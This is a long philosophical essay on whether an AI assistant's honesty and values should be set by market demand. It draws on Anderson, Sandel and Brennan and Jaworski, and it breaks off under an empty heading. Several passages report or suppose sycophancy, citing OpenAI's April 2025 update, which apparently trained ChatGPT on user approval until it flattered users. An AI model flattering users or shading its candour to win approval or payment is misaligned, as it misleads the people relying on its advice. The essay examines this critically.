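# Should honesty, moral guidance and political information from AI assistants be for sale?

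## What would it mean for demand to decide an AI assistant's values?

An AI assistant is a computer program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best known. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) defines advanced assistants as artificial agents that plan and execute sequences of actions on a user's behalf, in line with the user's expectations. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues foresee people using them as tutors and counsellors, and even for help choosing life goals.

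People subscribe to AI assistants, businesses pay to build the underlying models into their own services, and advertisers pay to appear near the answers. What these customers will pay for can therefore affect how frankly an assistant criticises a business plan, what advice it gives about a failing marriage, and how it presents an election.

Philosophers have long argued about which goods markets should allocate. Elizabeth Anderson holds that buying and selling a good can be the wrong way to value it. Michael Sandel argues that putting a price on some goods can corrupt them, and Debra Satz argues that some markets damage people's standing as equals. Little published work extends these arguments to AI assistants, so how they apply is mostly a matter of inference and depends heavily on how demand affects an assistant.

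### How a company sets an assistant's conduct

Training largely determines an AI assistant's values. A developer starts with a base model, a network that has learned to predict text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the later stages at the company behind ChatGPT. Staff first tune the base model on examples of ideal responses written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of "reward signals" rates them, and OpenAI adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety, fit with the company's written policy, and whether users like the response. Their relative weights shape the model's behaviour, so whoever sets the weights is choosing between values.

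OpenAI's written policy is the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents it as a target, usually up to three months ahead of what the models do. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, reorganises the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says that OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct their own applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. Some rules bind every customer, but truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that an explicit instruction can override.

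Product decisions make up the rest: what the assistant remembers about a user, which updates the company launches, and what standing instructions (the "system prompt") it gives the model. These decisions can change an assistant's behavior quickly. When an update made ChatGPT too flattering in April 2025, OpenAI rewrote the system prompt on a Sunday night and started restoring the earlier model the next day.

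### Four routes from demand to conduct

An assistant's values are demand-driven when the choices and payments of users, business customers or advertisers determine how it behaves. Demand can influence its behavior in at least four ways.

Demand can shape an assistant's values through training on user approval. OpenAI's April 2025 update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so approval affected training even though nobody had paid for flattery. OpenAI concluded that its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user when that is not warranted. User approval also influenced the decision to launch. People in a small trial liked the new model, while some expert testers found it slightly off. OpenAI sided with the people in the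 trial, which it later called the wrong decision. Experiments can test whether users would still choose such a model if they knew it was sycophantic.

Demand can also shape an assistant's values more slowly, through competition to keep users. A company whose users leave has less money for its next model, and that pressure can affect decisions that nobody at the company thinks of as commercial, such as how warm the assistant should sound. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) models this competition formally. In its analysis, providers want to steer users towards actions that the providers prefer. They first commit to a way of conversing, because training a model is slow and expensive. Each user then tries the available models and picks the provider that is best for her, so a provider that ignores her choice loses her. The paper distinguishes providers that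 can tailor their models to each user from those that must offer everyone the same one. When everyone gets the same model, the customers who matter most to the company will determine how the model behaves for the others too.

OpenAI says that it intends to optimise responses for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The word "non-beneficial" leaves much to interpretation, since someone still has to decide which hours of use benefit the user.

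Price tiers are the third route. A company that sells several plans decides which model each plan includes and how much use it allows. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) bars the assistant from pursuing revenue or upselling. In its example, a user on the free plan who is short of money asks about upgrading, and the approved reply says the free plan may still serve them well. This rule covers what the assistant recommends but not what the company puts into each plan, so a company could fully comply and still give subscribers a more candid adviser than everyone else gets.

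Finally, someone other than the user may pay, such as an advertiser or a business customer. ChatGPT now carries advertisements. In an example from the same version of the Spec, a shop tells its assistant to steer customers towards the shop's own products, and an approved reply does so even though the customer has asked for a competitor's product. People expect this from a shop assistant, but perhaps not from a general assistant they think of as their own. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026), a study of AI systems that make purchases for people, lists three ways of financing such a system: the buyer pays, a platform supplies it without a visible fee, or a seller helps fund it. The study's model excludes any incentive to recommend one seller, leaving that to separate empirical work.

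These routes weigh people's preferences differently. A thumbs-up from a poor user counts as much as one from a rich user, though heavy users give more of them. With price tiers and advertising, influence depends on money, and in advertising the money comes from advertisers rather than users. "Let the market decide" can therefore mean something close to a popular vote or something close to an auction.

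### Three questions that are easy to confuse

May a company charge for an assistant at all? This is a question about access, and a monthly subscription raises it.

May a company reserve an AI assistant's better conduct for paying users? Suppose the free and paid versions both answer every question, but only the paid version reliably points out the user's mistakes. Everyone has access to the assistant, but subscribers are paying for honesty.

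Should demand decide what counts as good conduct? The question arises even without payment or unequal access. If a company gives everyone the same assistant for free but defines a good answer as the one users rate highest, popularity sets the assistant's standard of honesty.

People can support selling access to a service but oppose selling better quality or letting demand set the standard. Most people accept that doctors charge for appointments. Far fewer would accept a careful diagnosis for some patients and a careless one for the rest, and hardly anyone thinks that the correct diagnosis is whichever one patients would pay most to hear. Gabriel and colleagues worry about access to assistants, which may give their users abilities that other people lack. They also argue that an assistant's conduct should follow principles that come out of fair deliberation in society, including laws, norms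 and ethical standards. This second point is about who sets the standard, and it would still apply if assistants were free.

### Willingness to pay

Willingness to pay is the most a person would pay for a good. It depends on how much money the person has as well as how much they want the good, so it can be a poor measure of how much they need it.

Suppose a candid answer about a loan contract would save a poor user $400, but they can spend only $5 on it. A rich user would gain $20 from the same kind of answer and would pay up to $20 for it. Answers cost the provider almost nothing to produce.

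| Price | Who buys | Revenue | Total gain from the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 for everyone | Both | $10 | $420 |
| $20 for everyone | The rich user | $20 | $20 |
| $5 for the poor user, $20 for the rich user | Both | $25 | $420 |

Suppose one person would gain $20 from using an AI assistant and can pay that much, while another would gain $400 but has only $5 to spare. A provider that must charge both the same price earns most at $20, so the person with twenty times as much to gain goes without. Comparing the gains in dollars probably understates the loss, because $400 matters more to someone with only $5 to spare.

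The objection that a user could borrow $20 to save $400 is weak, because lenders are wary of people with $5 and a user cannot know what an answer is worth before hearing it. The last row of the table gives a better objection: a provider that can tell the two users apart earns more by serving both, which is roughly what cheap and free plans are for. But the rich user can also sign up for the $5 plan, so the provider has a reason to make that plan worse. If the rich user is paying for candour, the provider has a reason to leave candour out of the cheap plan, and charging for access then means reserving better conduct for those who pay.

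The same arithmetic can decide how an assistant treats every user. Suppose the provider can ship only one model, either candid or flattering. A hundred users like the poor one would together pay $500 for the candid model, and thirty rich users who enjoy flattery would together pay $600 for the flattering one. Neither group would pay anything for the other model. The provider therefore earns $100 more by shipping the flattering model, although the candid one would have saved the hundred users $40,000.

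### The case for demand

None of this shows that anything else would do better, and there is a serious case for demand, which starts from respect for users' own judgement. People know things about their lives that no company or ministry knows, and they live with the results of the advice they take. A passage in the October 2026 Model Spec, quoted at length in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), warns that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces that person's judgement with its own. It also faults a model that optimises for immediate approval, so it supports only part of the case.

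Demand also rewards useful products. A provider whose assistant wastes people's time loses those users to a rival, even if no regulator notices the problem. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, sees some practical advantages in a related idea, aligning AI with the preferences people reveal through their behaviour. The data are available to the system, which can respond to them in real time, and welfare economists have studied the approach thoroughly.

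People disagree about honesty, morality and politics, and someone who lets demand decide an AI assistant's values does not have to say who is right. OpenAI gives a similar reason for having its models follow instructions from developers and users. It writes that if it trained them to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". OpenAI does not conclude that revenue should decide, but a defender of demand can use the same premise.

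*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) models part of this case mathematically. A user, Alice, must choose an action *a* without knowing the state of the world *y*, and her utility function *u*(*a*, *y*) measures how well each action serves her in each state. She can consult *k* AI providers, each of which has its own utility function *U*ᵢ and wants to influence her choice. No provider needs to share her aims. The paper assumes only that some blend of the providers' aims comes close to hers: there are non-negative weights *w*ᵢ and a constant *c* for which *w*₁*U*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ + *c* stays within a small error ε of *u* for every action and state. In one version of the game, Alice tests every provider and then uses only the best. The paper proves that in equilibrium she does nearly as well as she would with a perfectly aligned model.

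In one example, a doctor consults medical models sponsored by drug companies. Each model favours good treatment but also its sponsor's drug. If every relevant company has a model in the market, the biases offset one another and the average of the models' aims matches the doctor's.

This may not carry over to the assistants that people use, because the condition fails when all the providers lean the same way. Suppose that each drug company gains from selling its own drug, and that the best treatment is no drug. Every blend of their aims then still favours prescribing something. General assistants could share a similar bias if every provider gained from longer conversations or from flattering customers. The paper reports a test of its assumption in which a language model judged 1,000 ethical scenarios under a prompt that stood in for a human's values, and then under 100 rewordings of that prompt.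 The best blend of the reworded versions came substantially closer to the original than any single version did. But rewording causes errors in many directions, while commercial incentives may push providers in the same direction.

The theorem also includes no prices. Alice can choose any provider whatever her income, so the theorem supports competition for users but doesn't address willingness to pay. It assumes she can work out how well each provider would serve her, which is hard for someone who consults an assistant because the subject is unfamiliar.

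Gabriel raises three doubts about preferences themselves. People want things that harm them, for instance through ignorance or addiction. They also have preferences about how others should live, some of them malicious. And people who have had little may have learned to want little. A defender of demand can answer that executives and officials make mistakes too, and that users who err at least err about their own lives. That seems a fair answer to the first doubt but a weak one to the other two.

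The claim that demand can decide an AI assistant's values without any authority is weak, because someone has to choose how to measure demand. A company can train on a click made seconds after an answer, on whether the user renews a subscription, or on what the user thinks of the advice a year later. Each records what users want, but each would produce a different assistant. After the April 2025 update, OpenAI conceded that it was responsible for interpreting user feedback correctly.

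### Sale, competition and private provision

Objections to "the market" in assistants can have different targets. Agmon (2024), in *The moral limits of what, exactly?*, argues that philosophers in this field conflate several things, and separates them. Sale is the exchange of a good for money or another good. Agmon calls this commodification, though the word often means, more broadly, treating something as a good to be bought and sold and governed by market norms. Marketization adds a market system, with competition, prices that follow preferences, and customers who leave when dissatisfied. Privatization moves a good or service from public to private hands. A fourth category, alienation, concerns things people should not transfer even as a gift. Votes are the standard example, and advice hardly belongs with them.

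Judicial services are for sale in Agmon's sense, because the state pays judges and parties often pay court fees. But there is no market, because parties and judges do not choose each other. Ownership doesn't determine whether a service is run as a market either. A public health service can run on vouchers and competition, while private clinics can treat people by need under strict rules.

Agmon's taxonomy applies easily to AI, though Agmon does not discuss it. A company could sell subscriptions to an assistant whose standards of candour came from a professional code that no customer could alter. The assistant would be privately provided and sold, but demand would not decide its values. A government could also own an assistant and still tune it to whatever citizens clicked on. So a person can object to demand-driven values without objecting to subscriptions or private companies, because the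 objection is only to the part of marketization that lets preferences determine what the good is and who gets it.

Making the assistant free would not answer that objection either. Agmon points out that anyone who objects to allocating a good by preference should object just as much when people give it away by preference. Payment also doesn't show why a buyer wants something. Agmon notes that in a market it makes no difference whether the reason is medical need, fun or making somebody jealous. A provider that looks only at payments cannot tell a customer who wants a frank second opinion from one who wants help winning a quarrel.

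Gabriel draws a related distinction within AI research, between moral values and the value of a commodity. Aligning a system with values, in Gabriel's sense, means having it do what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines that. Citing Sandel, Gabriel adds that markets fail to capture the value of many things, or price them in obviously distorted ways, and gives love, friendship, the environment, justice, freedom and equality as examples. Honesty is not among them, and examples alone don't explain why a market price is the wrong measure for a particular good. That requires a theory of how people properly value different things, and Anderson's is the most developed.

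## Can a market value a good in the wrong way?

*The Ethical Limitations of the Market* (Anderson, 1990) asks how economic goods differ from other goods, and so which things people may properly buy and sell. Anderson's 1993 book, *Value in Ethics and Economics*, gives a fuller answer, starting from the claim that goods differ in how people should value them as well as in how much. Anderson and the philosophers who took up the argument write about topics such as surrogacy, kidneys, votes and marriage.

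### Ways of valuing

A mode of valuation is a way of caring about something. A reading guide from the University at Buffalo lists six that Anderson distinguishes: use, respect, aesthetic admiration, friendly appreciation, romantic intimacy and loving commitment. People who merely use a thing, such as a hammer, treat it as a means to their own ends and will swap it for anything that serves those ends equally well. People who love a child do not regard her as replaceable in this way, and valuing something for its usefulness, however great, does not amount to loving it.

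*Making Sense of Value* (Piper, 1996), a critical but admiring essay on Anderson's book, explains the theory. To value something for its own sake is to have a set of favourable attitudes towards it, and these attitudes bring standards for what one notices, feels, wants and does. Parents who felt proud of their children's successes but only mildly sorry when the children were in danger would not count as loving them. On this account, something is valuable if it makes sense for someone to value it, so people can make mistakes about value, including about how to value something. One of Anderson's examples is an ugly bracelet given by a friend. It makes sense to cherish it while the friendship lasts and to stop if the two become enemies, although the bracelet (and presumably its resale price) stays the same.

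Anderson then argues that a person can value something in a particular way only where a society upholds norms for that way of valuing. For example, people honour someone by applauding her or deferring to her on suitable occasions, which works because others recognise what the acts mean. If this is right, ways of caring depend on institutions that maintain these norms, and a change of institutions can leave people unable to care about something as they once did. The market is one of these institutions, and Anderson argues that its norms suit things we properly value by using them.

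### Five market norms

Anderson defines commodities as things that people properly treat according to the norms of the modern market. Rondel (2021), in *Semiotic Limits to Markets Defended*, quotes this definition and a list of five such norms.

Market relations are impersonal. Buyers and sellers are usually strangers, and they need to know only the terms of the deal. Someone who buys a train ticket owes the clerk the fare and ordinary politeness. She doesn't have to explain why she is travelling, which is often a relief.

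Each party may also pursue its own advantage, within the law, without considering the other's. A man selling his car does not have to tell a stranger that a neighbour is selling a better one for less, though he probably should tell his sister.

Market goods are exclusive, so a seller can keep the benefits from anyone who has not paid, and rival, so one person's consumption leaves less for others. A sandwich is both, but clean air over a city is neither, because nobody can charge residents for each breath and one resident's breathing does not leave less for the others. An AI assistant's answer fits only the first half of this norm, since a company can withhold it from people without a subscription but reading it does not use it up.

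Markets are want-regarding, meaning that they respond to what people want and can pay for, whatever their reasons. A bookshop sells the same atlas to a geographer and to someone who wants a doorstop. A pharmacist, by contrast, can sell a prescription drug only if a doctor has judged that the patient should have it.

Finally, in the economist Albert Hirschman's terms, dissatisfied customers respond by "exit" rather than "voice". A customer who dislikes a café's coffee goes to another café. She can complain, but she has no right to help decide what the café serves. A citizen of a town has a right to help decide how it is run, and can stay and argue.

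Rondel considers the list uncontentious but allows that some markets depart from parts of it. Notes from a Pomona College seminar record agreement only that the norms accurately describe what economic theory assumes about behaviour. Actual behaviour is more mixed. Barbers chat with the same customers for decades, and many car sellers are scrupulous. The norms are more convincing as a description of what the market permits. A seller who keeps his distance, puts his own interests first and tells the customer to take it or leave it has broken no rule of the market. Whether a good suits the market then depends on what would happen to it if its provider did everything the norms permit.

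### Gifts, professions and public goods

Pomona College's *Anderson's criticism of markets*, a course handout, summarises the cases in the 1993 book where market norms do damage.

The worth of a gift depends on who gave it and why. A gift usually calls for some return at an unspecified later time. If two friends take turns cooking for each other, and one starts handing over the exact cost of the ingredients after every meal, neither loses money, but the meals no longer strengthen the friendship as they did. In Anderson's terms, the payment treats a personal value as an impersonal one. A contract that divides up the housework in a marriage can also treat something the couple share as though it came in separate portions. Some feminists have wanted to bring marriage closer to market norms to correct its inequalities, and a wife who does all the housework may well prefer an enforceable contract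 to an appeal to intimacy. Anderson thinks correcting those inequalities does not require market norms.

Professionals such as doctors and lawyers work to standards set by their profession, which a customer cannot simply waive. A profit-making employer can press them to follow market norms instead. Anderson says that in medicine this leads to unnecessary procedures for patients who can pay and inferior care for those who can't. Even without bribes, an employer that rewards what brings in money puts doctors under pressure wherever that differs from good care.

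This is the closest of Anderson's cases to an AI assistant, which people also consult because they cannot easily judge the subject themselves. A policy such as OpenAI's Model Spec resembles a professional code because it sets standards before any particular customer arrives. But hospitals do not each write their own medical ethics, whereas OpenAI writes and can revise the standard that should restrain it, while also gaining from its assistant's popularity.

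Anderson's political examples are public roads, parks and schools. Privatising them can reduce people's freedom, because an owner can keep others out. It also replaces voice with exit, meaning that people leave instead of arguing for change. Parents who dislike a public school's history lessons can argue at a meeting, where they have to listen to other parents. If every family instead picks a school that already agrees with it, parents no longer have that discussion. Anderson thinks this matters especially in schools, because they train future citizens.

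The Pomona notes raise sensible doubts. They express a preference for people-watching in a clean, safe shopping mall over a dirty, dangerous park, and point out that local control of schools typically comes with unequal funding. These doubts count against any claim that public provision is better overall, but not against the narrower point that a citizen has a say over a public park that a shopper does not have over a mall.

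### The argument in steps

Anderson's case for limiting markets runs roughly as follows.

1. Goods differ in how people should value them, and for some goods use is the wrong mode, or at least not enough.
2. People express a mode of valuation through the norms they follow when they produce, exchange and enjoy a good.
3. The five market norms express use.
4. When people apply market norms to a good that calls for respect, appreciation or love, they therefore treat it in a way that does not suit it.
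5. If the practice spreads, they may also lose the customs through which they could value the good properly.
6. A society that wants its members to be able to value goods in different ways therefore has a reason to keep some goods, or some parts of their provision, outside market norms.

The conclusion gives a reason to limit markets, which is weaker than a case for prohibition. Rondel reads the argument against commercial surrogacy as a conditional claim that people must resist the market's spread into reproduction if they are to keep the capacity to value women properly. Anderson also argues that the limits increase freedom, defined as access to a wide range of significant options for expressing the different ways people value things. The Pomona seminar was not convinced. Its notes suggest that tolerating prostitution would probably make some people freer and others less free, and that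 whether it produces the attitudes to women that Anderson predicts is an empirical question. The notes also raise the question of whether her argument implicitly ranks goods, with market goods at the bottom. It does seem to need some judgement of that sort, because freedom alone cannot show that a particular good should be treated as more than something to use.

The argument is weakest where it moves from how people buy a thing to how they treat it. Sparks acknowledges in *Can't Buy Me Love* (2017) that people buy animals and clearly love them, and that collectors buy great works of art and respect them. Market norms shaped these purchases but had little effect on how the buyers treated what they bought. The step is stronger for services. Someone who buys a dog need never see the breeder again, but someone who buys advice keeps depending on the adviser, whose norms affect every answer.

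### Can social norms settle how to value something?

Piper objects to Anderson's claim that people must follow shared norms to value something at all. The claim would rule out feelings that people hide, cannot put into words or express badly. In Piper's example, taken from a television advertisement, a man gives a woman a jewel box at a candlelit dinner, and she finds a ceramic pin with a clown's face inside instead of a ring. He may have chosen terribly, but that does not show that he has no affection for her. The case of honouring makes the claim look more plausible than it is, because honouring someone is largely a public performance, more like promising than admiring.

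Anderson allows that a society may lack the norms its members need, and says the rational response is to invent them. Piper replies that people who see that a norm is missing must already value things in the way the norm would express, so valuing them that way cannot depend on having the norm.

Piper also notices that the theory uses "makes sense" sometimes to mean that other people can understand an attitude, and sometimes to mean that there is good reason to hold it. Shared norms help people understand an attitude. Everyone at the court of a vain king understands why the courtiers praise his poetry, but that doesn't show that the poetry is good. To justify a valuation, Anderson appeals to what people would endorse from a common point of view after exchanging reasons.

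So a custom of selling or not selling something cannot show whether selling it is wrong. A weaker version of the premise about norms still holds. Shared practices make it easier for people to value things in certain ways and for others to notice that they do, though people can also value things in those ways without shared practices. Institutions therefore matter, but the argument now needs reasons specific to each good.

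### Brennan and Jaworski's challenge

In Cato Unbound's *If You May Do It for Free, You May Do It for Money*, Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski argue that no such reason counts against selling itself. The title states the thesis of their book, *Markets without Limits*. They accept that nobody should sell slaves or nuclear weapons, but only because nobody should have them. A chapter of the book with the same title as the article applies the point to students who buy essays. The student does wrong by handing in someone else's work, which would be just as wrong if the essay were free.

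The chapter also accepts what it calls incidental limits, which rule out particular sales of things that people may otherwise buy and sell. A man who has promised his partner not to sell his old cameras should not sell them. A shop should not sell a baseball bat to a customer who has said he will beat someone to death with it.

To refute the thesis, a critic has to find something that people may do for free but not for money, and then show that no market design would remove the objection. Brennan and Jaworski think Anderson fails this test on surrogacy. If the problem is unscrupulous brokers and contracts that leave surrogate mothers heartbroken, they argue, the market could get rid of the brokers and change the contracts. If the problem is that the trade exploits surrogates' generosity, then hiring professors is wrong too, because professors who care about their students presumably accept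 lower pay.

The challenge is a useful test of any argument about AI assistants. An assistant that tells people comforting falsehoods misleads them even if it is free, so an objection to selling honesty has to identify something that the sale adds. Brennan and Jaworski suggest one possibility when they grant that "Incentives incentivize," so a market in something already wrong can make matters worse.

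Brennan and Jaworski's best-known target is the semiotic objection, their name for the argument that a sale is wrong because of what it expresses, whatever its other effects. In *Markets without Symbolic Limits*, a 2015 journal article, they answer that the meaning of money is a social convention. Among the Merina people of Madagascar, they report, a husband ought to pay his wife after sex, and failing to pay is disrespectful. They argue that because the meaning of money varies, people can change it, and should do so when keeping it means giving up too much. About 100,000 Americans were waiting for a kidney when they wrote their Cato Unbound essay. They argue that a market in kidneys could easily end the shortage, and that the main obstacle is a convention that treats such sales as degrading. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Markets without Limits* describes this as the economist's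 question of what people give up by keeping a code of meaning.

None of this makes morality itself relative. An excerpt from the book, posted on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2015), limits the claim to the meaning people attach to markets, and to cases where no other objection applies.

This argument seems right against an objection that rests on symbolism alone, since a convention about money is a poor reason to let someone die. But Rondel points out that the same test should apply to people's approval of markets. If people must give up meanings that have harmful consequences, they may also have to give up some of that approval, and Brennan and Jaworski do not explain why weighing the consequences should always favour more sale. The argument also depends heavily on there being no other objections, which critics of kidney markets would not grant.

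### What a purchase can reveal

Layman (2016), in *Expressive Objections to Markets*, accepts that market symbols are conventional and matter less than a market's benefits, but distinguishes what an action symbolises from the stance it embodies. If a daughter thanks her father for baking her a pie and puts it somewhere cool and clean, she is treating the pie as a gift, and this involves no symbol. Likewise, a cruel joke about one's mother is disrespectful even in a culture that regards cruelty to mothers as a sign of strength. Someone who opposes auctioning children for adoption can therefore object that bidders treat price as an appropriate way of dealing with a child, whatever auctions symbolise.

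Brennan and Jaworski published a response to Layman, announced in Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Dr. Seuss vs Daniel Layman* (2016). Layman leaves open whether any particular sale embodies a wrong stance, and it is often hard to tell from the sale alone. He also gives the example of a market the US government once proposed for betting on terrorist attacks. One person might place such a bet for fun and another to get a warning noticed. The distinction makes room for Anderson's argument but does not supply the missing reasons about each good.

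Sparks argues that every purchase expresses a preference for the thing bought over what the buyer could have had instead, and that no convention can change this. This matters when the thing for sale resembles something money cannot buy. A person can pay for applause but not for admiration, which is a response to qualities someone finds admirable, not to payment. Brennan and Jaworski sold acknowledgements in their book, and Sparks responded that the kind worth having comes from having helped. Someone who keeps buying the imitation when they could have the real thing seems to care little for the real thing.

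Sparks concedes that eating a hamburger does not show that a person prefers hamburgers to her family, and that a politician who buys votes may still wish that voters approved of her. Sparks therefore shifts from individual purchases to what a society expresses by permitting a market. In *Expressive Theories of Law*, Anderson and Pildes (2000) defend the related idea that collective agents are responsible for what their actions express. Votes are the strongest case for Sparks's view, because a voter who sells her vote can no longer give it. Yet Sparks agrees with Brennan that paying people simply to turn out is not wrong, and objects only when the money determines whom they vote for.

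Jonker (2019), in *The Meaning of a Market and the Meaning of “Meaning”*, doubts that these objections are really about expression. Smoke on the horizon can indicate a fire, because fire causes smoke, or it can express a call to war, because people have agreed on the signal. People can change what the signal means, but not the fact that fire causes smoke. Jonker argues that if a market indicates something bad, the real objection is to that bad thing. If the market only expresses something bad, Brennan and Jaworski can reply that people should change the convention.

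Jonker tests several published replies against this dilemma. Anthony Booth argued that anyone who accepts a market price signals that the good can be compared with money, even if she believes it can't. Jonker answers that she may just be taking the best terms on offer, whatever she believes about the good's value. Dustin Crummett appealed to costly signals, actions that a person would not take unless they were evidence of her attitude. Jonker thinks these mostly indicate what she wants others to believe, so any fault lies in wanting them to believe it. Jonker thinks Sparks's reply holds up best, but considers a purchase evidence of a preference rather than a statement of one.

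Jonker thinks the critics' objections remain plausible without the talk of messages. Anderson's objection to surrogacy then becomes a claim that the trade is a symptom of damage, or of a risk of damage, to relationships between parents and children. But the critics now have to produce evidence of the damage.

Jonker also discusses Mark Wells's example of a person who charges for rescuing a drowning child. The rescuer may save the child for free, and in fact must, but she may not demand payment. Jonker locates the wrong in her conduct, not in any message it sends. That seems correct, and it makes the case an apparent counterexample to the rule that people may do for money whatever they may do for free. Brennan and Jaworski could call this limit incidental, since it comes from a duty the rescuer already had. But some duties apply to every transaction of a certain kind. If a company owes all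 its users honesty, it wrongs them by charging extra for it, and the limit covers every premium subscription that includes such a charge. The literature on kidneys and votes does not establish whether companies owe all their users honesty.

### When a sale changes the good

Rondel thinks Brennan and Jaworski's challenge is about the wrong kind of market. They ask critics to consider single transactions, like those at a garage sale, which Rondel calls incidental markets. Anderson and other critics mostly object to pervasive markets, in which laws, institutions and prices organise the whole supply of a good. In Rondel's example, someone might permit one paid surrogacy to stop terrorists from setting off bombs, but still oppose a surrogacy industry. The market for AI assistants is pervasive, because a company that tunes a model to what customers pay for can affect millions of conversations at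 once.

Rondel's other main complaint is that Brennan and Jaworski discuss the meaning of money but hardly mention the meaning of the goods. Someone might similarly argue that a society may distribute anything by lottery. If others objected to allocating sexual partners that way, he could answer that lotteries have no essential meaning and that people should revise their feelings about them. His answer would miss the point, because the objection is about sex rather than lotteries.

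Rondel recalls that Bernard Williams took ill health to be the proper ground for distributing medical care, and that Robert Nozick asked whether barbers should then cut hair according to barbering need. Rondel thinks Nozick's joke shows a reluctance to take social meanings seriously. But it also shows that naming the purpose of a service does not settle who should receive it or who should pay. The purpose is a better guide to whether the job is done well. A surgeon who operates because the operation is lucrative has done the job badly, however the patient was chosen.

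A sale can also change what people receive. Anderson argues that a market that alters a good can't be called a more efficient way to supply it, because comparisons of efficiency assume the same end. Rondel applies this to the Merina. The respectful relationship in which a husband pays his wife may be a different good from the one Westerners have in mind. If so, the example does not show that one good can carry two meanings. But a critic could say the same about any awkward example, so this reply needs independent evidence that the good has changed. Such evidence exists for acknowledgements, because readers can't learn who helped with a book from a list that anyone can pay to join. Evidence about motives is harder to interpret, and the two sides disagree even about the standard example, a group of Israeli day-care centres that fined parents for late pickups.

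*Money, markets and meaning* (Lis-Clarke 2026), the most recent long treatment, defends objections of this kind but argues that people can tell whether they succeed only by applying them to particular cases. The thesis also reports Satz's doubt that a good's meaning is closely tied to how people distribute it, given that markets are usually just instruments.

### Is every interaction a transaction?

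Brennan and Jaworski distinguish giving from selling, and deny only that moving from one to the other can make a permissible act wrong. Chai (2026), in *Alignment as Institutional Design*, follows the economist Steven Cheung in rejecting the distinction. Cheung places all interactions on a continuum of contracts, from sales with exact prices to exchanges that rely on custom, courtesy and moral feeling. When a child smiles and an adult gives her candy, he considers the smile the price. In his view, people use markets where the transaction costs of formal contracts are low, and where those costs are high they rely on customs that serve the same purpose at lower cost.

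Chai writes about the inside of an AI system, not the sale of assistants. The paper proposes building a system from modules that compete for resources, under rules designed so that each module uses the fewest resources by behaving well. Using Cheung's broad definition, Chai counts these rules as part of the market, so the system needs no separate module for ethics. But Chai holds that people must define the modules and set the rules themselves, and cannot delegate this to the system.

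Anderson's question remains even if Cheung's view holds for all of human life and no goods lie outside the market. Smiles still differ, even if we call each one a price. If the child smiled only on sight of the candy and stopped when it ran out, most adults would notice and would mind. People would also still have to decide which kind of transaction suits which good, and Anderson's five norms describe only one kind.

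Cheung's point about costs suggests an explanation for the spread of markets. As contracts become cheaper, people should start putting explicit prices on things that custom used to handle. That would explain why companies come to sell candour or companionship, but it wouldn't show that either remains the same thing when it is sold.

### The objection that survives

The most defensible version of Anderson's argument does not rely on symbolism. Some goods are worth having only because the supplier responds to the right reasons. A job reference is useful if the referee based it on what the candidate did, and a diagnosis is useful if the doctor based it on the symptoms. Paying the doctor for her time does no harm, but if the payment determines her conclusion, the patient gets something that only looks like a diagnosis. This argument connects Sparks's point about admiration with Anderson's about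 the professions, and it holds in any culture, whatever its attitude to money.

Sparks's examples involve attitudes, which an AI assistant may not have, but the argument doesn't require them. A thermometer has no attitudes, but paying a technician to make it read 20 degrees in all weather still ruins it. An assistant's praise for an essay is likewise worthless if it doesn't depend on the essay.

Disguising the payment does not remove the problem. Payola is paying radio stations to play particular records. A respondent in the Cato Unbound exchange describes how the record labels' cash payments of the 1980s gave way to favours in kind, with nobody stating what the labels expected in return. Radio staff persuaded themselves that this was not corrupt. But a listener who trusts a station to pick records on merit is no better off under the new system, so the symbolism of cash cannot have been the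 only objection to payola.

Brennan and Jaworski could accept most of this and say that the fault lies in how people sell, not in what they sell. A rule that lets patients pay doctors, but lets nobody pay for a particular diagnosis, would satisfy them. It should also satisfy Anderson, who would describe it as keeping the content of the diagnosis out of the market while leaving the fee in. To that extent, they disagree only about labels. They might still disagree about how often providers would follow such rules when they could earn more by bending them, and the answer probably varies from good to good. For any particular good, the question is therefore which reasons have to guide the supplier if the good is to be worth having, and whether those reasons would still guide a supplier who did whatever paid best.

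## Does putting a price on a good change it?

Paying people to supply something can change their reasons for supplying it. Sandel bases much of his case against selling certain goods on this possibility. Part of his argument is about the purpose of particular goods, and the rest is a claim about human motives, which economists have tested with rewards for giving blood, fines and compensation payments.

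### From hired friends to kidneys

Sandel's essay in Boston Review begins with friendship, which money cannot buy. A lonely person can hire people to collect the post, look after the children or listen sympathetically, but doing these things for a fee does not make someone a friend, because the payment destroys the friendship the buyer wanted. Similarly, if the Nobel committee auctioned a prize every year, the highest bidder would get the medal without the honour.

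A kidney is different, because a bought one works as well as a donated one if the match is good. Opponents of kidney sales therefore have to argue that the sale degrades something other than the organ, such as the way people regard the human body.

Between these extremes are goods that can be bought but are worth less when they are. When Sandel wrote, one website charged $149 for a custom wedding toast and another sold ready-made ones for $19.95. A bought toast may bring the groom to tears, but most grooms would value it less if they learned that a stranger wrote it for money. Sandel observes that such a toast may work only because it deceives people. Similarly, an elite university that admits students on many criteria can quietly sell a few places to donors without spoiling the honour of admission, because outsiders cannot tell who got in on merit.

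Sandel does not place an AI assistant's answers on this scale, and different answers belong at different points. A correct reading of a loan contract is still correct when a subscriber has paid for it, just as a bought kidney still works. Praise for a business plan is more like the toast. If a company has trained its assistant to give praise that keeps customers paying, the praise may please a user, but probably only until she finds out about the training.

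### Why fair terms are not enough

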